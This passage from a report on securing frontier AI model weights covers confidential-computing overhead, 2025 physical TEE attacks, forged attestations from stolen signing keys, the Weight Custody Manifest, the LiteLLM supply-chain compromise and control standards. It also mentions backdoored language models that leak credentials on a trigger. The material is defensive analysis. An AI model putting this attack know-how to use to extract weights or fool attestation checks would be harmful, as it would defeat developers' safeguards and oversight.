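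Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that better software can't remove. This traffic is heaviest while the model processes the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048. Training slows down more because it involves constant traffic between GPUs. One training run, which used a lower-precision number format, took 24% longer and isn't included in the headline range of 10–13%.

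Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if this technology appears to have low overhead, and they assumed the technology was secure. But they also published the unfavorable results, and their method of changing only the protection is sound.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on an older Nvidia chip, the H100. They rented a protected machine with one GPU from Google Cloud and ran two small open-weight models. They report throughput gaps of 11.5% to 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower speed. As a share of the normal speed, the loss is about 10% to 17%. Their advice to reserve 15–25% more capacity still makes sense, because making up for a 17% loss takes about 21% more machines. When requests came in at a steady rate, the first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer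 to appear.

These results don't show that the newer chip caused the improvement, because the software, models and workloads all differed. Wang and colleagues also ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off, so they measured the speed of a system that skipped the first step in the table above.

Size is a further constraint for frontier models. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total, so a 1 TB model would fit on one machine. A 3.6 TB model, the size that Brown and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, would need at least three machines. With protection on, a network card can't exchange data directly with a GPU's memory, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this slowdown. They expect TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices, to help eventually, but the hardware and drivers they used don't yet support it.

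### The SL5 draft's criticisms

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in a Weight Enclave to protect a model even if an attacker controls the host, the computer that sends the accelerator its work. Blackwell GPUs do not meet this goal because their memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can also defeat the GPU's. In their draft, they call for accelerators that can block the host's access to their memory on their own, store their keys in a dedicated secure component and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

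Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to withstand. This is a serious gap at SL5, where attackers could bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery.

The draft's other criticism, described earlier, is that an attacker can combine approved operations to leak weights. In a hypothetical example, one approved operation copies a block of numbers within the accelerator's memory and another sends a finished answer to the host. An attacker who controls the host could use the first to copy weights to the location where the second reads the answer.

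*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a research design, built for a Huawei accelerator card, that addresses both the dependence on the CPU and the risky combinations. The card's own small control processor starts a minimal operating system and measures it as it loads. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the card, which controls access to its own memory, and the host only passes data along. The firmware also checks the sequence of tasks, so a host can't rearrange approved operations into a new program.

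The researchers tested the design with then state-of-the-art language models. They reported minimal overhead and didn't have to change the AI software. These results are encouraging, but they come from a prototype on one older chip. The design also doesn't meet the draft's requirement for tamper protection around the computing cores. American developers are unlikely to trust Huawei's hardware with their weights, so the design will help them only if their own suppliers adopt it.

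Thiergart and colleagues say new hardware security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to press chipmakers for them now. They also want developers to test a sample of each hardware delivery to check that the features work as promised.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Researchers published three practical physical attacks on TEEs in the autumn of 2025. In each case they placed a small device, called an interposer, in the connection between a server's processor and its memory:

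| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Low | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A signing key from Intel's SGX, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including signing keys for attestations |

Intel's SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that, in the WireTap tests, the researchers used their forged attestations against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. One test network accepted their machine as trusted and sent it a secret on which the network's security depended.

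TEE.fail matters most for AI because the protected versions of Nvidia's GPUs rely on TDX or SEV-SNP. The researchers said they extracted some of the signing keys from fully updated machines in trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). They used such keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while the attestation falsely showed that Nvidia's protection was on.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes deduce a secret from the pattern without breaking the encryption itself. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Restoring that kind of protection requires redesigning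 part of the processor, so a software update can't do it.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it didn't plan any mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel didn't plan any either, according to SC Media.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre's physical security. An attacker has to install a device inside the server, and *TEE Anchor* notes that this is harder in a guarded data centre. A remote intruder who controls the operating system can't install one, so a TEE is still a strong defence against him unless he also has a signing key taken from another machine.

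The case for TEEs is much weaker when the operator is the threat. A cloud company's technicians can open its servers, and a customer who hosts a closed model can open the servers in his own data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued several months before the attacks that TEEs should be designed to withstand physical access. Until they are, a model owner has to rely on guards, cameras and inspections to keep the operator honest, although TEEs were supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

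### What a stolen signing key gives away

The key broker checks only a signed statement from the machine that requests the weights' key, not the machine itself. Someone who has stolen a signing key from one processor can therefore forge a statement on any computer. He copies in the approved fingerprints, which usually aren't secret, adds his own public key and signs it. Because the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the broker sends him the weights' key.

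A thief could steal the signing key from an unguarded server he bought himself. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even a processor from another chipmaker could then pass as one with Intel's protection. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but owners may protect those less carefully because they assume nobody can decrypt them. A thief who copied the file years ago could also open it now.

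Checking the GPU separately doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation report. Nvidia's attestation report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attacker can present the forged CPU report with a genuine one from a GPU he owns.

Customers have the same problem as the broker, because if their software accepts a forged statement, it encrypts their prompts in a form the attacker can decrypt. One stolen key could defeat the broker's check, the customer's check and the encryption of the stored weights, so these are not three independent layers of defence.

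The owner can reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from a list of machines it knows are in guarded buildings. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs itself, and the WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting anyone join as a trusted machine. This makes keys stolen from unlisted servers useless, but a key stolen from a listed server still works, so the list protects the weights only as well as its least secure machine is guarded.

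### From RAND's advice to products on sale

In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5 but agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step. RAND said a correct implementation would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but that the technology wasn't yet ready for production.

Confidential computing on GPUs was on sale by 2026. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* reports a security evaluation by CENSUS of Google's combination of Intel TDX and H100 GPUs, done while it was still in early access. Wang and colleagues could rent it as a cloud service. The measured slowdown is small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing, at least for inference on one machine with well-adapted software.

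RAND also set three conditions for using the technology to protect weights, and progress on those has been slower:

| RAND's condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The TEE resists physical attacks | Not met by the main commercial products |
| The TEE generates the weights' key and is the only place that stores it | Possible, but difficult on some systems |
| The TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's response | Attestation can show which code is running; auditing it is up to the owner, and combined operations can still leak |

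RAND pointed out in 2024 that the GPU versions lacked physical protection. The 2025 attacks showed that a similar gap on the CPU side was cheap to exploit.

Some of the commercial products also don't suit frontier models. The Google service that Wang and colleagues tested requires a machine type with a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory. A 1 TB model would need at least 13 H100s. The eight-GPU Blackwell machine has enough memory, but Asad and Grunseid had to modify the software to get some of their best results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a reference design and doesn't say that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

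## Open-source protocols for protecting weights

To protect a model with confidential computing, its owner has to get the encryption, attestation, key release and serving software right, because a mistake in any of them can expose the weights. Large AI companies can hire specialists to design all this, but most smaller developers, cloud companies and customers can't. The case for open-source protocols is that experts could do the design once, in public, and everyone else could reuse it.

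Customers seem to need the help. In a survey reported by Fortanix (2026), which sells confidential computing, 93% of AI leaders understood that traditional encryption doesn't protect data while AI is processing it, but only half could fully verify that they had protection during inference. Vendors' surveys tend to show demand for their products, but the gap is plausible because attestations are hard to check correctly.

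Shared protocols could also benefit a developer whose own security is excellent. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre holding them. A developer therefore gains little from better protection at its own sites if its weights are also stored at a badly protected site elsewhere.

A public design also lets outsiders look for flaws, and buyers can request it specifically. A bank could require every supplier to pass the same published checks, which is easier than comparing each one's private description of its server security.

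### Kerckhoffs's principle

A defence can be published safely if its security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a system works, and replacing it takes years, whereas a key is short, needed by few people and quick to change.

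AES, the standard cipher for encrypting stored files, follows this principle. The US government chose it in 2000 after a public competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. Knowing how AES works doesn't help a thief guess a 256-bit key, because there are still 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a number with 78 digits.

The principle applies to other defences too. In inference verification, the provider checks a random selection of replies, and that selection serves as the key. An attacker can know exactly how the verification works and still get caught, as long as he can't predict which replies the provider will check.

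Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its design becomes public, but it doesn't require defenders to publish everything. Anthropic's redactions in its security roadmap are consistent with the principle if its defences would survive disclosure. Kerckhoffs also didn't claim that publishing a design makes it secure, and public code may go unreviewed.

Weights also differ from keys in that their owner can't replace them after a theft. If a thief steals a decryption key, the owner can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but this doesn't help if the thief has already decrypted a copy or kept the old encrypted file.

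### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run closed models in their own data centres or in clouds that keep data within one country. A contract can forbid them to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce the ban there. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this problem. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a preview for developers, with a specification, a software kit and a set of tests.

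Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A model reaches a customer's server roughly as follows:

1. The builder of the model writes a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. These include the fingerprints of approved serving software and the hardware evidence required. The builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.
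2. The broker records which manifest to accept. Otherwise a customer could write one with weaker conditions, sign it with his own keys and present that instead.
3. The customer's server asks the broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once. This prevents anyone from replaying old evidence.
4. The server's CPU, and its GPU if the manifest requires it, produce signed evidence tied to the challenge.
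5. The broker checks the evidence against the manifest, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it, and releases the weights' key in a form that only this running program can read.
6. The server has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

Steps 3 to 5 closely resemble the attestation process cloud services already use. WCM adds a common format for the conditions, a second signature, and rules for withdrawing permission.

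Withdrawal is useful if, for example, researchers find a flaw in a processor that the builder had approved. But it depends on the customer's server running the approved software and having a reliable clock. A customer who can turn the clock back may be able to delay the expiry. Siddique also warns that a Python program may mark a key as deleted without removing it from memory. The server would also need to erase the decrypted weights.

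MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* also aims to close the gap between a single check at the start and continuing assurance. The specification, released for public review at version 0.9.6, comes with a threat model and a guide to matching it with existing security controls.

### What the 91 tests leave out

OPAQUE's public test suite has 91 cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. OPAQUE's reference software passes them all. Since OPAQUE wrote both the software and the tests, this is a check for mistakes in the logic, and Siddique says it isn't independent certification.

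The tests use synthetic certificates instead of real ones from chipmakers, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. This is a large omission for a standard meant to protect AI models, because the weights are on GPUs most of the time. A builder would have to test the actual hardware separately.

The public demonstration runs the broker and the server's logic in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran a version of it, the broker released the key to approved software and refused it to software with a different fingerprint. The program didn't use protected hardware or load any weights.

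OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These tests are more relevant, but the account of them is the company's own. OPAQUE also says that two separate builds of the software kit were identical across 5,948 files. This helps customers confirm that they have the published code, though that code may still contain flaws.

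Even a perfect implementation of WCM would accept a forged statement signed with a key stolen from a processor. OPAQUE acknowledges this and points to the research on physical attacks. WCM also can't verify that the approved software is safe, so an approved program with a function for exporting the weights would still get the key to the weights.

OPAQUE sells confidential computing, so it gains if developers come to expect the checks in WCM. Companies often write open standards for this kind of reason, and it doesn't make the design wrong, but outside implementations and tests matter more because of it. No AI developer or cloud company appears to have announced that it uses WCM to protect a production model.

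A neutral owner might help. In August 2026 OPAQUE gave the Linux Foundation another standard, TRACE, which records evidence of how AI agents and other sensitive programs ran. OPAQUE had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」* (2026). People and automated systems downloaded TRACE about 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, but the downloads don't show how many organisations use it or whether anyone uses WCM.

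### Other open tools

WCM handles only the release of a key. It relies on other software and hardware to start the machine safely, run the model and show where the files came from. Open projects exist for each of these jobs, but only some of them keep anything secret:

| Tool | Main purpose | What it keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing, Sigstore | Show that a model's files match what the signer signed | Nothing |
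| SLSA | Record how and where somebody built a piece of software | Nothing |
| Confidential Containers | Run packaged software inside a TEE | Weights and customer data, from the machine's operator |
| OpenTitan, Caliptra | Check firmware as a machine or chip starts | Their own keys; other secrets depend on the rest of the system |
| OpenPCC | Let customers send private prompts to a model | Prompts, from the service's operator |

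In model signing, the publisher computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The user then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files and datasets together, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a version using Sigstore, a free service that can sign with a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's online identity, so the signer doesn't have to guard a permanent key. Sigstore's ordinary service keeps a public log, so a company with a secret model might prefer a private log.

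Signing can catch changes that testing would miss, because changing even one weight after signing would change the hash. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When people used the model through a coding tool, a trigger made it hand over a project's credentials. In another experiment, attackers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves.

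A signature doesn't prevent theft, since a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one. It also can't reveal a backdoor added before signing. It can still protect closed weights indirectly, by keeping a tampered coding model away from staff whose credentials give access to those weights. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, says that Nvidia is adopting OpenSSF's format for its model catalogue. This is evidence that the format is used for models that companies distribute, but it is little evidence of how developers handle closed ones.

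SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the software used with the weights. A build service produces a record, called build provenance, that identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the source code and build process that produced it. SLSA's first build level requires only that this record exist. The second requires a hosted service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps that a project controls. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, has accepted signed provenance records since 2024.

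Provenance shows where the finished file came from, not whether the source code is safe. A valid hash, an honest build and a safe program are separate claims, and the blog post *Model Weight Registry* warns more generally against labelling a model "verified" without saying what was verified.

**Confidential Containers** starts containers inside protected virtual machines and gives them secrets only after attestation. A container packages a program with the other software it needs, and many companies use a system called Kubernetes to run containers across large numbers of machines. The user also has to set rules for what Kubernetes may do, because an administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container.

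In October 2026 Fortanix announced support for the project, and it is writing open-source plugins that connect Confidential Containers to its own attestation and key management products. More than 20 companies support what Fortanix calls the advancement of secure AI adoption, but Fortanix doesn't say in its announcement that they all use the software. The open-source plugins can also depend on a commercial service, so a customer might be able to read every line of a plugin and still have to trust Fortanix's key manager.

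Nvidia has a similar design for running proprietary models on other people's machines. Its *Trust & Threat Model* makes the platform operator responsible for firmware updates, networking and keeping the service available, but the operator should never receive decrypted weights or the keys to them. This clear division of duties is useful even to a company that writes its own software.

**Open roots of trust.** A root of trust is the component that starts first and checks the software that follows. If it is compromised, it can report that a compromised machine is secure. OpenTitan, which Google and the British nonprofit lowRISC began in 2019, is an open-source design for a separate security chip. Google announced in 2025 that manufacture of production chips had begun. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is an open-source block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor.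 Support from four large companies shows serious intent, but a count of the AI servers using Caliptra would be stronger evidence of adoption.

Anyone can inspect these designs, but a buyer can't easily check that the chip he receives matches them. He can verify software by compiling the source and comparing hashes, but to verify a chip he may have to take a sample apart under a microscope. An open root of trust also wouldn't have stopped the 2025 attacks, in which researchers read data as it passed between the processor and its memory.

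**Private inference.** OpenPCC is an open-source protocol that the company Confident Security modelled on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for private AI requests. The customer's software encrypts each prompt for an attested server and sends it through a relay that hides the customer's identity. This protects customers' privacy from the service, but it gives the same privacy to a weight thief posing as a customer.

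*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere uses confidential computing to keep customers' data private from both Cohere and cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the whole serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. The product isn't designed to hide weights from Cohere, but code that auditors had checked for data leaks would also be a good starting point for protecting weights.

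### The LiteLLM attack

Adopting open-source software can also give an attacker a new way in. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions of it. The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to find security flaws:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
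|---|---|
| 28 February | A bot exploits a flaw in Trivy's automated workflow and steals an access token. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, repairs the visible damage but leaves the attackers some access |
| 19 March | The attackers publish a malicious version of Trivy |
| After 19 March | LiteLLM's build system runs the poisoned scanner, which steals the credentials for publishing LiteLLM |
| 24 March | The attackers upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI |

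Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* describes the first of these events. TeamPCP, the group held responsible, seems to have targeted security tools deliberately. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* say such tools often run in environments with valuable credentials.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes: all the steps of LiteLLM's build system shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases, and the system did not require a specific version of Trivy, so it could pick up the malicious one automatically.

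The poisoned packages searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, then encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. The malicious code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Cloud credentials stolen from an AI developer could give attackers access to the storage that holds its model weights.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine about three hours after the first upload. Snyk estimates that LiteLLM had 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or about 425,000 in three hours, although an unknown share would have been of older versions.

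In August the security company CloudSEK linked about 434,000 stolen files from the campaign to more than 2,500 organisations, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. These organisations may have been exposed, but a company's name in a file doesn't prove that anybody broke into the company.

Reading LiteLLM's public source code wouldn't have revealed the attack, because that code was clean and the attackers had skipped the normal release process. A user who required a signed record from the official build service could have rejected the packages, which is a strong argument for SLSA. But a signature alone might not have helped, because the attackers could have stolen the signing key if LiteLLM had kept it with its publishing passwords.

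Some users escaped because they had pinned LiteLLM by telling their systems to install one particular version. LiteLLM's official container image did this. Pinning by hash is safer than pinning by version number because it also detects a changed file under the same number. But a pinned program doesn't receive urgent fixes until somebody updates it. LiteLLM has since pinned more of its tools, started to sign its container images, and planned a waiting period before it accepts new releases.

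Confidential computing would not reliably stop this kind of attack. If a developer built a poisoned package into its serving program and then approved the result, the hardware would measure the program correctly and WCM's broker would release the key for the weights to it. A limit on outgoing data would still slow the theft, which is a reason to keep that limit outside the program's control.

### Who maintains the code, and who uses it

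Open-source projects often depend on very few people. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the project's volunteer maintainer and had gained permission to publish releases. Freund noticed only because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

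Funding helps but doesn't remove the problem. LiteLLM has a company behind it, and after the attack Dholakia and Jaff advertised for a security engineer and for someone to keep the build system secure. An AI developer that relies on an open protocol to protect its weights could pay for maintenance and audits at a small fraction of the cost of training a model, but each developer has some incentive to let the others pay.

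Widespread use of the same code also makes a flaw in it more valuable to attackers. A state that finds an unknown flaw in one company's own key broker can attack that company, but if 20 companies share the broker, the same flaw may work against all of them. They would also share the fix, and together they could afford far better reviewers than most of them could alone. Sharing is probably better for organisations that would otherwise write a poor broker themselves.

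The largest developers have less to gain from open-source protocols because they can afford their own specialists and their systems often differ from those that open projects support first. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, while OPAQUE's hardware trials used an Nvidia GPU and AMD and Intel servers. A common protocol would be most useful to a large developer when its model has to run on a customer's machines.

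The open code usually depends on closed firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Nvidia, for example, doesn't publish the source code of the firmware its GPUs rely on. An auditor could approve every line of a key broker and still have to trust the chipmaker's code to produce accurate evidence of the chip's state. Caliptra could open the part that starts first to inspection, but not everything that runs after it.

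No protocol does much to stop theft by an employee who already has legitimate access to unencrypted weights. A bribed engineer might also add a hidden export function to the serving program and get it approved. WCM's requirement for two signatures makes this harder if the custodian inspects the program independently, but helps very little if the custodian simply signs what the builder sends.

### How far these tools can take an organisation

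Open-source protocols should help most at RAND's lower security levels. An organisation moving from SL1 to SL2 mostly needs to apply known measures consistently, and free tools can make many of them easier. Signed files and pinned dependencies reduce the chance that a professional attacker gets in through a poisoned download, but the organisation still has to find its stray copies of the weights.

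Open tools can also meet some of SL3's requirements. Confidential Containers and a well-run key broker can stop administrators from reading the weights of a running model, which fits RAND's aim of letting people use weights without direct access. SL3 also requires an insider threat programme, approval by several people and tight limits on copying, which depend mostly on management. A smaller developer could plausibly reach SL3 sooner with these tools, but only if it also put those measures in place.

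SL4 requires the weights to be encrypted while in use, so a tool like WCM could be one component. The available versions don't meet SL4 by themselves. RAND also calls for resistance to physical attacks, hardware limits on output, and four independent layers of security. Open tools that all rely on the same processor's signing key aren't independent of one another.

At SL5, open-source projects may help most by making hardware inspectable. Projects such as Caliptra give chipmakers a shared starting point for the secure component that the SL5 draft calls for in accelerators. An organisation would still need isolated networks, guarded buildings and trustworthy staff.

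## Published standards and legal duties

Control standards deal with the company as a whole, since even a company with all the right software can leave an old copy of the weights on an unguarded server. A control is a condition that has to hold whatever software the company uses, such as "two people approve every full copy of the weights". Controls can cover staff, buildings and paperwork as well as machines.

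An auditor can check a control by reading documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing the system. For the rule about copies, she might compare the last 20 copies with the approval records, then have an engineer try to make a copy with only one approval. If the engineer can make the copy, the company fails the check, even if its written policy is good.

### How a general rule becomes specific to weights

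Much work on AI security standards starts from SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST wrote it for federal computer systems of every kind, so many controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay is a document that selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system.

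Here are three controls from the catalogue, with invented entries for a company that guards weights:

| Control | General rule | Adapted to weights | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two people have to authorise certain actions | The actions include making a full copy of the weights | Try to make a copy with one approval |
| MP-6 | Wipe storage media before disposal or reuse | The media include every drive that has held a checkpoint | Try to recover data from a sample of wiped drives |
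| SC-7(10) | Prevent data from being taken out, and test this at set intervals | The test file is as large as the compressed weights | Try to send the file out of the network |

The details in the third column can change the result of an audit. A network might let 10 MB of customer records out unnoticed and still stop the theft of 71 GB of model weights, so a test designed for ordinary secrets would not show whether the weights are protected.

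RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* has real examples of the same process. One is an ordinary rule about tracking and destroying old hardware, which RAND ties to the risk that somebody could recover weights from discarded equipment. Other controls apply only to weights. They require a developer to encrypt the weights and grant access by role, so a researcher who moves to another team should lose any access her new job doesn't need.

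The guide also recommends keeping video and entry records for computing facilities for 90 days. An auditor can easily check this, but it can give false comfort because an advanced intruder may go unnoticed for years. By then, the footage of whoever planted a device would have been deleted.

### RAND's SL3 standard

In August 2026 RAND expanded its 2024 benchmark for Security Level 3 (SL3) into a fuller standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. They are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, the attackers that define SL3.

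The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. That number is close to the 30 left on its 2024 list after excluding the eight that probably need an OC4 or OC5 attacker.

RAND designed the standard so that a developer could introduce it in stages over six to 12 months. That means five to ten controls a week, though a large company would already have many of them in place. Controls that change how researchers work are likely to be the hard ones. For example, if the standard keeps the 2024 rule against direct read access, a developer would have to replace popular debugging tools as well as edit its settings.

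The timetable also suggests how far the industry is from SL3. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times' sources said, the standard mostly requires them to finish the work they have started and prove they have done it. It could make more difference to smaller developers, which can now get a complete list of requirements instead of hiring people to write one.

The standard is voluntary and isn't designed to stop state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft to do that. Both are overlays on SP 800-53, which should make it easier for a developer to move from one to the other, because the controls keep the same numbers and much of the audit evidence carries over.

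### What ordinary standards miss

Companies already hold certificates for general security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from an American think tank, compares these and several others with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It concludes that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, but that none of the most widely used ones was designed for AI training. The main gaps are:

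- **Internal traffic.** Ordinary standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a network. In training, most of the traffic runs between AI chips, at speeds that make inspection difficult, and the connections often have no point where anyone could inspect it.
- **Management systems.** Administrators use a separate set of controllers to restart servers and update their firmware. An intruder who takes these over can spread through a whole cluster.
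- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint lets a long training run resume after a failure, but it is also a portable copy of the model. Existing standards don't say enough about who may read it.
- **Hardware suppliers.** Few companies make the important parts, so a buyer has little power to insist on better security.
- **Response to an attack.** Shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time, which gives managers a reason to delay.
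- **Emanations.** Outside classified facilities, standards rarely call for adequate protection against someone reading a machine's electromagnetic signals.

As a result, developers either treat a training cluster like any other data centre or make up their own rules. The Foundation recommends overlays instead of a new standard, starting with the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. In the meantime, it wants developers to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and to isolate the management network.

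The gap on checkpoints may matter most, because a company could pass a general audit without anyone asking where its stray copies are. The report covers only training, and serving a model raises further problems, such as customers who collect its outputs.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST also has a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which covers both training and serving. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. The draft came out on 27 July, and the comment period closed on 25 September. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

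Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone matters most for APIs because it contains an AI gateway, a server that receives every outside request and passes it to a machine running the model. The gateway can count the tokens each customer uses, limit the rate of requests, and filter prompts and answers. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a "critical security chokepoint" and want operators to monitor it closely.

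They warn that ordinary API access rules are often inadequate for language models. A traditional API has a limited set of functions, so the operator can let a customer look up an order but not delete one. A language model has one function that accepts almost any text, so permission to use it reveals little about what the customer will do.

The draft treats distillation as one of four attacks that work through prompts. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log each query with its answer and to have an AI system screen prompts before the main model sees them. They write that data centres "must strive to detect and mitigate such attacks". An auditor could hardly check compliance with that requirement, since almost any effort would satisfy it. The draft also has no specific measure for linking accounts, although the campaigns of 2026 spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

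Guo and Tomlinson devote one sentence to outbound limits, noting that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of data passing in and out. They give no figure and don't say which centres should do it. They are more specific about insiders, and count AI agents among them because agents can act on their own inside the network.

Two of their claims are too strong. They write that a "zero trust" design, which checks every request, including those from inside the network, prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. This can't be true if that component is the server holding the decrypted weights. They also present confidential computing as protection against a data centre's own operators, without discussing the physical attacks of 2025.

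The draft leaves out the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats from suppliers and insiders but leave it to related work to cover those areas fully. A company could therefore adopt every recommendation and still be vulnerable to a bribed technician who installs an interposer. NIST plans to cover the missing areas separately, so the draft is best understood as groundwork for a standard.

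These efforts may prove compatible. The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks in the same session on RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 overlay, the NIST draft and a wider framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another speaker presented an overlay on the US rules for secure government rooms, which would address the gap on emanations. NIST may not adopt any of this, but the shared programme makes competing and incompatible lists less likely.

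### ETSI's requirements for computing platforms

ETSI, one of three official European standards organisations, has gone a step further than NIST and published actual requirements. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), numbered TS 104 033, is for people who design the hardware and software on which AI runs. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so the choice of verb decides what a designer can skip:

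| Defence | ETSI's verb |
|---|---|
| Keep stored and transmitted models confidential | Shall |
| Check the system software at startup | Shall |
| Ban remote logins with full administrator rights | Shall |
| Stop customers who share an AI chip from using each other's part of it | Shall |
| Allow decryption only on designated hardware | Should |
| Protect the connection between the CPU and the AI chip | Should |
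| Watch network traffic and control anything abnormal | Should |
| Make log entries impossible to alter | Should |
| Detect attempts to learn sensitive data from a model's answers | Should |

The required measures would stop many careless mistakes, but several of the defences that matter most against weight theft are only recommended. A platform may send data only to authorised parties, yet a thief's accomplice with an ordinary customer account would count as authorised. A designer could apparently meet the data transmission requirements without anyone monitoring how much data leaves.

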